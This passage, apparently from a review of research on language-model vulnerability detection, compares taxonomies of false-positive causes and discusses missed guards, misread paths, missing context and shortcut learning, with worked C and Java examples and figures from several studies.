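| Context not seen | truncated interprocedural context | interprocedural semantic error | context and scope isolation |
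| Path misread | incorrect control flow; path-insensitive analysis | control flow misunderstanding | control flow misinterpretation |
| Guard missed | missed key program points | data flow misunderstanding; incomplete evidence | trust boundary and sanitization misjudgment |
| Operation misclassified | incorrect program-point classification | flawed premise (about a function) | library and API hallucination |
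| Definition or threat misjudged | prompt deviations | flawed premise (about trust); over-inference | vulnerability definition misapplication |
| Facts invented | – | hallucination | speculative and hallucinated analysis |

Several categories do not fit in the table. Li and colleagues list misunderstood language features, such as Java blocks that close files automatically, and ignored data types as separate causes. Huang and colleagues have one category for arithmetic and data types and another for concurrency and object lifetimes. The remaining categories all come from Lu and colleagues and include contradictions within an answer, looking at the wrong part of the code, and padding with generic remarks.

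All three groupings include unseen context, misread paths and missed guards, although the researchers used different models and methods. This overlap is a good reason to treat these as real kinds of error. The frequencies are much harder to compare because each team counted something different.

In the answers that Lu and colleagues studied, every model's most common errors were in understanding code and in logic. DeepSeek-V3, for example, argued from incomplete evidence in 109 of its 456 answers, collecting support for its conclusion but passing over a check or other fact against it. Invented facts were less common, with 21 cases for Grok 4. These counts cover more than false positives, because the 2,846 flawed answers also include missed security flaws and 725 answers with the right verdict.

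Huang and colleagues separate false positives from missed flaws, and the causes differ. In one setting, where Qwen2.5-Coder judged vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, misread control flow accounted for 32.0% of the false positives but only 6.1% of the missed flaws. Errors about library functions accounted for 17.7% of the false positives and 5.2% of the missed flaws. Misapplied definitions and errors about concurrency were generally more common among missed flaws. The pattern is plausible, since a model that overlooks an early exit will tend to report flaws that aren't there, but it depends on unchecked labels from a single model.

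### Labelling one report step by step

A false report can have several causes, so Li and colleagues check for them in a fixed order and record the first that applies. They look first for misclassified operations, then for missing context or an impossible path. Next they look for misunderstood code, such as a missed guard, and finally for departures from the prompt or from the definition of the flaw.

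One of Claude Code's reports concerned a memory leak in the Linux kernel. This sketch keeps only the relevant steps:

```c
int create_cache(struct zs_pool *pool) {
    pool->handle_cachep = kmem_cache_create(/* ... */);
    if (!later_step(pool))
        return -1;            /* handle_cachep not released here */
    return 0;
}

struct zs_pool *zs_create_pool(void) {
    /* ... */
    if (create_cache(pool))
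        goto err;
    return pool;
err:
    zs_destroy_pool(pool);    /* releases it through destroy_cache */
    return NULL;
}
```

Claude Code noticed that `create_cache` can return early without releasing `handle_cachep`, and it reported a leak.

1. Did the tool classify the operations correctly? Yes: `kmem_cache_create` does create something that the program must later release. The labeller moves on.
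2. Did it have the necessary context and follow a possible path? The early return is possible, but the analysis ended at the edge of the function. The caller still holds `pool`, and when `create_cache` fails it jumps to the error handler, which releases `handle_cachep`. The labeller records "context not seen" and stops.

The answer to the next question, whether the tool missed a guard or a release, would also have been yes, because this grouping counts a missed release as a missed guard and the call in the error handler leads to a release. If the labeller had asked the two questions in the opposite order, the same report would count as "guard missed".

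Other reports fail at the first question. In one, a model mistook a variable named `new` for a pointer to newly allocated memory, probably because `new` allocates memory in C++, and warned that it might be null. That mistake gives the report the label "operation misclassified", regardless of any other errors in the analysis.

Several labels often fit the same false report because one error leads to the next. While reading the explanations, Lu and colleagues noticed that a model might misread the control flow and then use that misreading as a premise for an unsupported claim about the cause of a flaw. In the `save_name` example, a model that hasn't seen the caller may assume that an attacker chooses the length of the name, and then construct an attack from that assumption. Multiple labels can record every error in such a chain, but if each report gets only one label, the choice of which error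 to record determines which cause looks most common.

### Do misclassified operations cause most false reports?

Li and colleagues attribute 63.33% of the false positives (3,734 of 5,896) to misclassified operations and 14.60%, the next largest share, to unseen context. The 63.33% figure depends heavily on which tools are in the pool, so it is weak evidence that models mainly need to learn which operations are dangerous.

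The following shares come from adding up the published counts for each tool. "Path misread" combines two of the original causes.

| Cause | All tools (5,896) | Model-based tools (4,008) | Same, without IRIS on GPT-4 (2,138) | Claude Code (103) | Static analysers (1,888) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation misclassified | 63% | 75% | 64% | 42% | 38% |
| Context not seen | 15% | 8% | 11% | 19% | 28% |
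| Path misread | 11% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 22% |
| Guard missed | 9% | 9% | 13% | 18% | 10% |
| Language features or data types | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Definition misjudged | <1% | <1% | <1% | 0% | 0% |

Almost a third of the pool (1,888 false positives) comes from static analysers that don't use a language model. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the 4,008 false positives from model-based tools, and misclassified operations caused 88% of IRIS's 1,870. Removing the static analysers raises the share caused by misclassified operations to 75%, and also removing IRIS with GPT-4 lowers it to 64%. This is close to the share for the whole pool only by coincidence. Each of the five specialised detectors also appears twice, once with its original model and once with GPT-5.4.

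In IRIS, CodeQL follows up every source and sink that the model labels, so one wrong label can produce many false reports. For example, IRIS labelled Java's `Map.put()`, which stores a value in an in-memory table, as a sink. Its 1,640 reports based on misclassified operations probably came from far fewer wrong labels.

Static analysers can also produce many false reports from a single misunderstanding. Of CodeQL's 6,345 reports about null pointers in Gpac, 4,827 arose because the project's programmers don't check the results of certain functions. They skip the check because those functions never return null when used as intended. Without the limit of 300 reports per tool and project, these reports would have dominated the whole pool.

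Percentages can also hide an improvement. When IRIS moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4, its false reports due to misclassified operations fell from 1,640 to 116, and those due to missed guards fell from 80 to 45. Yet the share due to missed guards rose from 4% to 21%, because reports due to misclassified operations fell faster.

The order of the questions also affects the figures. The labeller asks about misclassified operations first, so that category includes every report with such an error, whatever else is wrong with it. Each later category includes only reports not already placed in an earlier one. Unseen context may therefore have contributed to many more than 14.60% of the false positives.

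Li and colleagues ask about the operation first because a report about a harmless operation is false however well the tool traced the path to it. This is a sound way to choose one label per report, but it doesn't show which remedy would prevent the most false reports, because a report with two errors may disappear when either is fixed. A model may also misclassify a project's own function because it never opened the file that defines it. More context would then prevent an error that Li and colleagues count as a misclassified operation.

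An earlier version of the same paper ranked the causes differently. People labelled 385 reports by hand and attributed 136 false positives to shallow data-flow reasoning, 69 to wrongly identified sources and sinks, and 46 to overlooked points in the code. That version covered fewer tools and no general coding agents, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to any single decision. Still, the change is a good reason not to treat the 63% as a general fact about language models.

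The Claude Code column is the most relevant for readers who use a general coding agent. Misclassified operations are still the largest group, with 43 of 103 false positives (41.75%), but unseen context, missed guards and misread paths together account for more. In 20 of the 103 cases, the code that showed the report was false was elsewhere in the project. Claude Code could have opened it, so access to a whole project doesn't ensure that an agent reads the relevant part. Codex made only nine false reports, which is too few for useful percentages. Three came from misclassified operations and three from missed guards.

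Separate evidence suggests that tools find more memory leaks when they know a project's own functions. Li and colleagues gave four tools the correct list of functions that allocate and release memory in each project, and changed nothing else. On 50 known memory leaks, Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. The detector RepoAudit, which had found none of the leaks, found 24. The published results give only recall, so they don't show whether the lists would also have reduced false reports.

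Only 4 of the 5,896 false positives in this pool are labelled as misjudged definitions. This is surprising because most of the strictly false reports from Anthropic's scan of curl described real bugs. One reason is that the labeller checks for this error last. The tasks also differed, because the tools in this pool searched for eight specified kinds of flaw, and a real memory leak presumably counted as a true report whether or not an attacker could use it. A study that asked maintainers to judge severity would probably find many more errors of this kind.

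### How reliable are the automatic labels?

Li and colleagues checked 425 of Codex's cause labels by hand and found 87.76% correct. They sampled up to five cases for every tool and cause, separately for C/C++ and Java, so rare causes had more weight than in the full pool. Adjusted for the actual frequencies, the estimated accuracy is 92.52%. Most mistakes were on reports with several causes, where Codex applied the order inconsistently.

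These errors are too few to overturn the main finding. Even if every wrong label had added a report to the misclassified-operation group, correcting them would lower that group's share only from 63% to about 56%. The composition of the pool and the order of the questions matter more, and checking the labels can't detect either problem because the human checkers followed the same rules.

GPT-5's labels for the twelve reasoning failures agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.72. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 87.76%, which doesn't subtract chance agreement. The number of labels that GPT-5 and the humans shared, divided by the number that either used, was 0.73.

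This is substantial agreement by the usual conventions. It is enough to conclude that errors of understanding and logic are far more common than invented facts, but small differences between two categories or two models could come from the labelling.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A grouping based only on false positives misses wrong explanations that accompany correct verdicts, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed `sprintf` for a flaw in `strncpy`. In the experiment with ten models, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) had a root cause that did not match the reference. The share was 34.6% with the plain prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the CWE. Even for Grok 4, one of the strongest models in the test, it was 30.5% with the plain prompt.

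GPT-5 counted a root cause as wrong if it named the wrong variable, function, path or check, left out an essential link, or was too generic. Some of the 725 explanations were therefore vague rather than false. GPT-5 compared only the root causes, so an explanation with faulty steps could still pass if its root cause was right. People who reviewed GPT-5's judgements found that 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances were mistaken. If those rates hold for the correct verdicts, the true share of them with wrong explanations is about 29%.

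Luck probably explains much of the 30.3%. Half of the samples were vulnerable, so a coin toss would get 50% of the verdicts right, and the ten models together got 52.5% right. At that accuracy, many correct verdicts are lucky guesses, which seldom come with the right explanation. That figure therefore applies to these mostly older models on hard samples, and it should be lower for a detector that gets more verdicts right.

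The gap is clearest when a verdict counts only if its reason is also right. Under the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reached F1 scores of about 60% to 65% on verdicts alone, and between 29% and 50% when the reason also had to be right. Agents that fetch their own context from the project appear to do better. In an exploratory test by Lu and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex scored 78% and 81% when the reason had to be right, though they may have worked on different samples from the other models.

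### The same reasoning on repaired code

Patched pairs make wrong reasons easier to detect because the repair removes the real cause and leaves most of the function unchanged. A model that identified the real cause should change its verdict after the repair. If it wrongly flagged `sprintf` when the flaw was in the `strncpy` call, its verdict should stay the same, because the repair doesn't touch `sprintf`. That verdict counts as a success on the vulnerable version but a false positive on the repaired one.

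Lu and colleagues therefore also scored the two versions together. A model passed only if its reasoning matched the reference on both, so it had to identify the flaw in the old version and explain why the new one was safe. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 passed on fewer than 30% of the pairs.

The paper concludes that a model that correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand the repair more than 70% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the percentage is of all pairs, including those where the model never found the flaw. Suppose a model explains the flaw in 40 of 100 pairs, and in 28 of those it also explains the repair. It passes on 28% of all pairs, but it understands the repair for 70% of the flaws it finds. A model that finds nearly every flaw but rarely understands the repair could get the same score, and only that model would keep reporting most of the flaws it had found after someone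 fixed them.

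## Why do models misread program paths and overlook existing checks?

Models often report an already repaired flaw because they wrongly judge the repair incomplete. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,000 patched pairs and attributed only about 9.5% of the false positives to a failure to recognise the repair. In most of the others, the model recognised the repair but made this mistake. To decide whether a check is complete, a reader has to know which paths lead to it and what the surrounding functions guarantee.

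### The deciding code is in another function

The memory leak that Claude Code wrongly reported in the Linux kernel was a mistake about ownership, meaning the responsibility for releasing memory. The caller could still find the cache through `pool` and release it. A slightly different function would contain a real leak:

```c
int create_cache(void) {
    struct kmem_cache *cache = kmem_cache_create(/* ... */);
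    if (!later_step())
        return -1;            /* no other code can reach the cache now */
    /* ... */
}
```

The only pointer to the cache is now a local variable, which disappears at the early return. In the original version, the `pool` parameter suggests that the caller might clean up, but to confirm this, a reader has to follow the code through `zs_create_pool`, `zs_destroy_pool` and `destroy_cache`. Li and colleagues describe this case in their 24-project comparison and observe that Claude Code often reported suspicious places before fully checking the data structure or path involved.

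Reading the calling code can also confirm that a reported flaw is real. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in libgit2, a Git library, that parses packets of network data. For an empty packet, the function returned a success code and set its output pointer to null. That would be harmless if every caller checked the pointer, but one caller used it without checking.

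A similar flaw in a Linux driver for sharing USB devices is even harder to see from the function alone. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes `put_busid_priv`, which releases a lock belonging to its argument. The fix added a check for a null pointer, but nothing in the original function suggests that the pointer could be null. The risk came from error paths elsewhere in the driver. A model that sees only this function can correctly flag it only by assuming that callers may pass a null pointer, and the same assumption would lead it to flag many safe functions.

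### Steps that can't happen in the same run

In the editor Vim, a model read two alternative versions of a function as if the program ran one after the other. Vim has a separate version of `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar` for each of several operating systems, and another file calls the function twice in a row. In simplified form:

```c
/* gui_haiku.cc: only in builds for the Haiku system */
void gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar(scrollbar_T *sb) { /* ... */ }

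/* gui_w32.c: only in builds for Windows */
void gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar(scrollbar_T *sb) { /* ... */ }

/* window.c */
gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar(/* ... */);
gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar(/* ... */);
```

In Vim's source code, the model matched the first call to a function with the Haiku version and the second with the Windows version. No build contains both versions, so the program path it analysed cannot occur. This mistake is easy to make with text search, which returns both definitions for the function's name, and the two calls look identical. Vim's build instructions determine which version is included, but a model that reads only the source files may not see them.

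Ordinary conditions rule out paths too. This invented function uses the `struct user` from the first example:

```c
void log_user(const struct user *u, int verbose) {
    const char *name = NULL;
    if (verbose)
        name = u->name;
    count_visit(u);
    if (verbose)
        puts(name);
}
```

When two `if` statements both test `verbose` and its value doesn't change between them, the program either enters both or skips both, so two of the four combinations are impossible. A report that `puts` may receive a null pointer is a false positive because it requires the program to skip the first and enter the second. A check on a value can also make a path impossible. The length check in `handle_request` prevents `save_name` from copying 40 characters, even though the code contains every statement on the path to that copy. Automatic feasibility checks can rule out some of these impossible paths.

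Li and colleagues attributed 18 of Claude Code's false positives to path errors. Of these, 15 involved a control flow that the program doesn't have, and 3 involved a branch or value condition that the model ignored. For the static analyser CodeQL, ignored conditions were more common than impossible control flow, with 142 cases against 110. Claude Code therefore seems better at handling explicit conditions than at working out which code runs. Part of the difference may come from the labelling, because the labeller checks for impossible control flow before it checks for ignored conditions.

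Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. The detector RepoAudit has a model extract paths from the code, then applies fixed logic to them, so an error in a path ends up in its findings. Impossible control flow caused 58 false positives with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 31 with GPT-5.4. But the total number of false positives barely changed (385 and 395), because GPT-5.4 misclassified more harmless operations.

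### Guards that don't look like guards

The check that makes an operation safe may sit inside a function whose name gives no sign of it. Li, Xu and colleagues take their example from a program that assembles a message out of parts. The original code stored the message's length in a 16-bit number, which overflowed on messages of more than 64 kilobytes, and the repair switched to a larger number type. The repaired code works roughly like this:

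```c
/* the function under review */
size_t len;
/* ... */
message = erealloc(message, len);
strcat(message, part);

/* elsewhere in the project */
void *erealloc(void *ptr, size_t size) {
    void *p = realloc(ptr, size);
    if (p == NULL)
        eprintf("out of memory");   /* ends the program */
    return p;
}
```

GPT-4o received only the first part. It reasoned that `erealloc` might fail and return null, like the standard function `realloc`, and that `strcat` would then write to a null pointer. But `erealloc` never returns null. If allocation fails, it calls `eprintf`, which ends the program. Someone who opened `erealloc` could still miss this, because the name `eprintf` suggests that the function only prints a message.

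Li, Xu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's reasoning was sensible, since even a human expert couldn't judge the function reliably without the missing code. They blame the test rather than the model. This is a fair point about benchmarks, but a developer who received the report would still have to find out that it was false. A more useful answer would state the assumption, for example "unsafe if `erealloc` can return null", but tests that accept only yes or no don't allow such an answer.

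Some guards don't appear anywhere in the code. The same function reads its incoming data assuming it is at least 12 bytes long. The assumption holds, but no line checks it, and the model reported the read as a vulnerability. Li, Xu and colleagues consider it almost impossible in practice to give a model this kind of knowledge. Including more of the project's code wouldn't necessarily help, because the rule may be written only in a protocol description or known only to the programmers.

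A check can also be missing because the program doesn't need one. For example, Gpac's programmers leave out null checks after certain calls. CodeQL falsely reported these omissions because of a fixed rule, but a model that has learned to expect a null check after such calls can make the same mistake.

### Why a missing check is easy to claim

Reporting a missing check means claiming that, for at least one combination of caller, path and input, a dangerous value reaches the sink with no guard on the way. One real example proves the claim, but refuting it requires showing that no such combination exists, by checking every caller, every path from each caller, and every rule the callers follow.

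Models often claim a flaw without giving an example that demonstrates it. They can write "the length is not checked" after reading ten lines, which is true of those lines even if the code checks it elsewhere. Li and colleagues note that both general agents and specialised detectors typically look for a risky starting point and follow the data from there. These tools often infer the risk from nearby code and overlook a sanitizer further along.

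`save_name` had one caller, so one search was enough to find it. With 40 callers, all of them safe, a model that judged each one correctly 98% of the time would judge all 40 correctly only about 45% of the time, if its errors were independent. In the other 55% of cases, it would mistake at least one safe call for an unguarded one. Some callers are also hard to find, because a program may call a function through a stored pointer or a framework without naming it. And most callers of a public library function are in other people's programs, so a reviewer can learn what they must check only from the documentation.

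Refuting a report takes more work as the project grows, while writing one takes about the same amount. A model that must answer quickly or can see only one function will tend to produce false positives unless it leaves out suspicions it hasn't proven.

### Does more code in the prompt help?

When the code that determines whether a flaw is real lies elsewhere, the direct remedy is to give it to the model. Early tests rarely did this. In *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT in Software Security Applications*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked only whether a piece of code had vulnerabilities. On short synthetic programs, GPT-4 found 49 of 50 flaws and wrongly flagged 7 of 50 safe samples. On functions from real projects, it found only 17 of 34 flaws and wrongly flagged 6 of the 34 repaired versions. The false positive rate rose only from 14% to 18%, while recall fell from 98% to 50%.

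*To Err is Machine*, by Steenhoek and colleagues, reported worse results in 2024. According to *Context-Enhanced Vulnerability Detection Based on Large Language Model* (2025), the models in that study got between 50% and 60% of their verdicts right, which is close to guessing. Some newer models do far better on single functions. In the test by Dahiya and colleagues, the counts for Codex 5.3 imply that about 83% of its verdicts were right, though on different functions. But newer models don't always do better. On pairs from PrimeVul, GPT-4.1 got 52% right when it saw only the function. Its recall was 83%, but its false positive rate works out to about 80%.

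Li, Zhang and colleagues, who ran that GPT-4.1 test, attribute the over-reporting to the missing context. They gave GPT-4.1 only the function, so their comparison can't confirm this. They did add context for two much smaller models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, which they had trained to classify functions. Each model classified the function alone and then with its callers, callees and global variables attached, up to 1,024 tokens in total. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which is possible because half the functions in each test set were safe.

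| Dataset | Model | Recall, function alone | Recall, with context | False positive rate, function alone | False positive rate, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 63% | 73% | 57% | 68% |
| PrimeVul | UniXcoder | 69% | 56% | 56% | 48% |
| TitanVul | CodeBERT | 60% | 72% | 51% | 64% |
| TitanVul | UniXcoder | 71% | 68% | 44% | 43% |
| CleanVul | CodeBERT | 68% | 54% | 56% | 49% |
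| CleanVul | UniXcoder | 71% | 62% | 54% | 52% |

Recall and the false positive rate moved in the same direction in every row. The extra code changed how often the models reported flaws but didn't make them better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, and accuracy fell slightly in all six comparisons. UniXcoder's false positive rate on PrimeVul fell by 8 points, but its recall fell by 13, so the false positive rate shouldn't be read alone.

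The same team got better results by selecting the context and training a larger model to reason about it. Their system, CPRVul, uses GPT-4.1 to write a short security profile of each caller, callee and global variable and to score its relevance. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on worked explanations, then judges the function together with the highest-scoring pieces. On PrimeVul, CPRVul had a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 33%, compared with 75% and 44% without the selection step. Selection therefore removed about a quarter of the false positives but also missed about a tenth of the flaws the system would otherwise have found. On TitanVul, selection made little difference to either figure.

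The largest gain was on flaws in permissions and access control, where the deciding check is often in a caller. On 24 safe PrimeVul functions of this kind, UniXcoder, which saw only the function, made 16 false reports and CPRVul made 5. CPRVul also found two more of the 24 real flaws than UniXcoder did. However, CPRVul uses a much larger model with different training, so the gain can't all be attributed to context.

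### When the model has the code and still gets it wrong

Li, Xu and colleagues make the strongest case for context. They gave the models each function along with the functions it calls and its type declarations, and they argue that earlier researchers underestimated the models by leaving these out. Their best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 67% of its verdicts right. They also report that models wrongly flagged only about 10% of repaired code as vulnerable. If both figures describe the same model, it found only about 44% of the flaws. The judging also focused on the known flaw in each pair of vulnerable and repaired code, so it probably left out false reports about other lines.

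Lu and colleagues supplied even more context: callers up to three levels away, called functions, type definitions, global variables and imported libraries. Their ten models still did little better than chance. Even DeepSeek-R1's F1 score was below the 67% that a program would get on a balanced test set by calling everything vulnerable. The samples, prompts and scoring differed from those of Li, Xu and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it unlikely that missing context explains most of the poor results in earlier tests.

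The reasoning errors that Lu and colleagues describe are consistent with this explanation. Even when its prompt contains all the necessary code, a model can misjudge when a loop ends or which branch the program takes, or overlook a check that refutes its argument.

Lira and colleagues tested four more recent models on real vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. They gave each model the vulnerable function in three forms: alone, with the functions it calls, and with the functions that call it. On functions available in both forms being compared, adding the called functions cut GPT-4.1 Mini's recall from 74% to 54%. Adding the callers cut GPT-5 Mini's recall from 88% to 77%. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall stayed between 97% and 99%. Gemini 3 Flash's recall fell by up to four points, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

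Every function in this experiment was vulnerable, so the results can't show whether context reduces false positives. A model that reported every function would have had perfect recall. In a manual check, Haiku had named the right flaw in the right place for 243 of 251 functions, so it wasn't just reporting everything, though it may have remembered some of these published flaws from its training. The falls in recall are also hard to interpret without safe functions for comparison. The added code may have made GPT-4.1 Mini less likely to report any function, or less likely to report only the vulnerable ones, which would mean it got worse at telling the two apart.

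### Long prompts and long files

Context limits can't explain the losses in that experiment, because adding the called functions only raised the average C prompt from 2,367 tokens to about 4,800, far below the models' limits. More likely, the extra functions distract a weaker model, either because they contain suspicious code of their own or because they make the target look well protected. Lira and colleagues suggest something similar for the two GPT models, but their data doesn't show whether this is right.

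The position of the added code matters too. When Li, Zhang and colleagues put the same selected context before the function instead of after it, CPRVul's false positive rate on PrimeVul rose from 33% to 40%, and its recall rose from 68% to 72%. Accuracy differed by only about two points, which is a reason to try both orders but not enough to make either one a rule.

Recall clearly suffers with much longer inputs, as it did when Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of kernel code instead of 3,300. In the 24-project comparison, the flaws that Codex and Claude Code missed tended to be in longer files than the ones they found. Two specialised detectors, IRIS and INFERROI, did not have this problem. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tools analysing a compact representation of the program, such as a control-flow graph, instead of whole source files. Their data on file length covers only missed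 flaws. Models plausibly overlook more guards in long files too, but nobody measured that in these experiments.

### Agents that look up the code themselves

An agent can avoid some irrelevant code by opening only the functions it needs. In JitVul, a benchmark of flaws that often span several functions, agents that fetched callers and callees on demand were better than plain models at correctly judging both the vulnerable and patched versions of the code. Plain models often had higher F1 scores, as Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) note in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. The two measures can disagree because a model that reports nearly everything as flawed can get a high F1 score on balanced pairs, even though it rarely judges both versions correctly.

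Galea Curmi and Wilde came closest to testing the effect of context in an ordinary security review. They had agents search a production TypeScript codebase whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. Each agent received file names and line ranges, investigated the files, and then rechecked its own findings. In some runs, the prompt also included a call graph (a map of which functions call each other) with notes on sources, sinks and guards. In others, the agent got a small part of the graph and a tool for looking up the rest.

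The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run, followed by the false discovery rate, which is the share of reports that are false, counting undecided findings as false. All three columns use the same detailed base prompt.

| Model | No added context | Call graph in the prompt | Graph tool on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5; 6.5% | 80.0; 5.3% | 77.5; 8.1% |
| Composer 2.5 | 91.5; 11.2% | 87.0; 18.3% | 71.0; 14.7% |
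| GLM-5.1 | 71.5; 28.4% | 42.0; 29.4% | 35.0; 13.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.0; 20.8% | 25.5; 32.9% | 17.0; 15.8% |

With the prompt held constant, only Gemma found more vulnerabilities when given the call graph, and its share of false reports rose by 12 points. For GPT-5.5, the share fell by about one point, but the number of real findings also fell by 6.5. The paper's headline result is more favourable to context, reporting that the call graph raised a severity-weighted count of findings by 20% to 86% for the three weaker models. However, that comparison starts from a minimal prompt, so it measures the combined effect of a better prompt and the graph, as Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge.

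For GLM-5.1, the on-demand tool halved the share of false reports, but it also halved the number of real vulnerabilities found. GLM's runs cost about $71 each without added context, $24 with the graph and $15 with the tool, and Composer's costs fell similarly. The runs without added context may have involved much more investigation, in which case the table partly measures effort. GPT-5.5's costs were nearly equal in all three conditions, so its row is a cleaner comparison. Each figure averages only two runs, and the number of findings from one model could change by a third between runs.

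GPT-5.5 probably gained little from the graph because it was already looking up what it needed. But an agent with access to the callers doesn't always read them, as Claude Code's false leak report showed. Explicitly telling the agent to read the callers before it reports a missing check may help more than putting more code in the prompt.

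## Why do models mistake safe code for a known kind of bug?

Sometimes a model has all the code it needs and follows the right path, but is wrong about what an operation does. That is how one model in the study by Li and colleagues came to mistake a pointer named `new` for newly allocated memory. This invented C code invites the same error:

```c
struct node *new = &pool->first;
new->count++;
```

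The pointer refers to a node already in `pool`, so it can't be null. A model that mistakes `new` for the C++ keyword will report that the program doesn't check for a failed allocation.

IRIS's labelling of Java's `Map.put()` as a sink was a similar mistake. A typical call looks like this:

```java
settings.put("theme", request.getParameter("theme"));
```

This line stores a word from the user's request in a table in memory. It can do harm only if other code later retrieves the word and uses it, for example to open a file. The call that opens the file would then be the sink. With `put` labelled as a sink, CodeQL reports the harmless storage, which is very common in web applications.

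These misclassified operations suggest that, more generally, a model may learn which features tend to accompany flaws, such as certain function names, memory operations or the length of the code, and report a flaw whenever it sees enough of them. This shortcut often gives the right answer because `strcpy`, for example, does appear in many overflows. But safe code has the same features, and a repaired function keeps nearly all of them.

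Researchers can test whether a model relies on shortcuts by editing the code it reviews. Such a model should keep flagging a function after someone has fixed the bug. Its verdict should also change when someone renames variables or adds comments, although neither edit affects what the program does.

### Repaired code and unrelated safe code

Huang and colleagues tested how repairs affected their five small fine-tuned models. They used about 24,700 vulnerable functions and two kinds of safe code: repaired versions of those functions and unrelated functions. One set of models learned to give only a verdict, while another learned to write out its reasoning first by imitating GPT-5.4's explanations.

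The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after training on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones.

| What the model learned to write | Safe code in the test | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | unrelated functions | 84% | 23% |
| Verdict only | repaired versions | 97% | 94% |
| Reasoning, then verdict | unrelated functions | 61% | 27% |
| Reasoning, then verdict | repaired versions | 63% | 60% |

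The verdict-only model wrongly flagged 22.78% of unrelated safe functions but 94.38% of repaired functions. The other four models behaved almost identically, wrongly flagging 94% to 95% of repaired functions. Huang and colleagues use the term "Semantic Trap" for this pattern, in which a model looks competent as long as the safe code in the test doesn't resemble the vulnerable code.

When the model wrote out its reasoning, its false positive rate on repaired code fell by 35 points, but its recall fell by 34. It still flagged vulnerable and repaired versions at nearly the same rate, so it had become less likely to report flaws without getting better at recognising repairs. On unrelated functions, it got worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

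The 94% may be too high for unfamiliar code. Both tests supposedly drew on the same vulnerable functions, yet the verdict-only model's recall rose from 84% to 97% between them. The paper doesn't explain the rise, but the team may have split each collection into training and test parts separately. Many vulnerable functions in the test on repaired code would then have appeared in the model's training data, and the model would recognise both them and their near-identical repairs.

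Another of its experiments avoids this problem. When Qwen3-8B was trained and tested on patched pairs, with both versions of each function kept on the same side of the split, it flagged 72% of the vulnerable versions and 62% of the repaired ones. This result is still poor, and it shows that adding repaired functions to the training data as ordinary safe examples isn't enough. Training this way also led the model to flag 75% of unrelated safe functions.

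### Altering code without changing what it does

Huang and colleagues also altered their test functions in seven ways, such as renaming parameters, adding comments and inserting code that can never run. The F1 scores of the verdict-only models fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points, while those of the reasoning models mostly fell by about one point or less. These effects are modest, and F1 scores don't separate false alarms from missed flaws.

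Lu and colleagues ran a harder test on larger models. They took 100 short programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of synthetic examples with known flaws. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then made changes such as renaming variables and adding unused code. Two of the researchers marked the lines that caused each flaw so that the changes would leave those lines intact. Every altered program had to compile, and people checked that its meaning had not changed.

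The reasoning score is an F1 score in which a report counts as correct only if it gives the right cause. With the basic prompt, the ten models' average score fell by 26.7 points, from about 53% to 27%. When the prompt named the CWE, the average fell by 14.5 points.

The published precision and recall let us calculate how many false reports each model made. Each test had about 50 vulnerable and 50 safe programs. The arrows go from the original programs to the altered ones.

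| Model | Flaws explained correctly, basic prompt | False reports, basic prompt | False reports, CWE named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 37 → 13 | 20 → 45 | 2 → 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 → 12 | 22 → 41 | 2 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 → 14 | 38 → 50 | 25 → 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 → 24 | 10 → 7 | 2 → 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 41 → 31 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 8 |

Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made about twice as many false reports on the altered programs as on the originals, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts. DeepSeek-R1 made fewer, and QwQ-32B went only from two to four. Both of these models' scores fell mainly because they missed more flaws or gave the wrong cause. Naming the CWE helped Gemini most, and it then made only five false reports even on altered code.

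When the prompt named the CWE, Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose score improved on altered code, from 51% to 58%. Lu and colleagues found that it explicitly recognised the alterations, and they suspect that Anthropic had trained it to resist them. But its false reports rose from 25 to 49, so it flagged almost every safe program. Its score rose only because it also flagged more of the vulnerable programs.

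The general fall has two other possible causes. Juliet is public, so the models may have seen the original programs in training and recognised them. Some of the fall may also come from removing the telltale comments and names, because the paper leaves open whether the original programs were scored before or after that removal.

### When a repair makes code look more dangerous

Function length is the shortcut with the clearest evidence. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, studied four small code models, including CodeBERT, that give each function a probability of being vulnerable. A detector should give a function a lower probability after a repair. On 564 patched pairs from PrimeVul, CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher probability in only 41.9% of pairs, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

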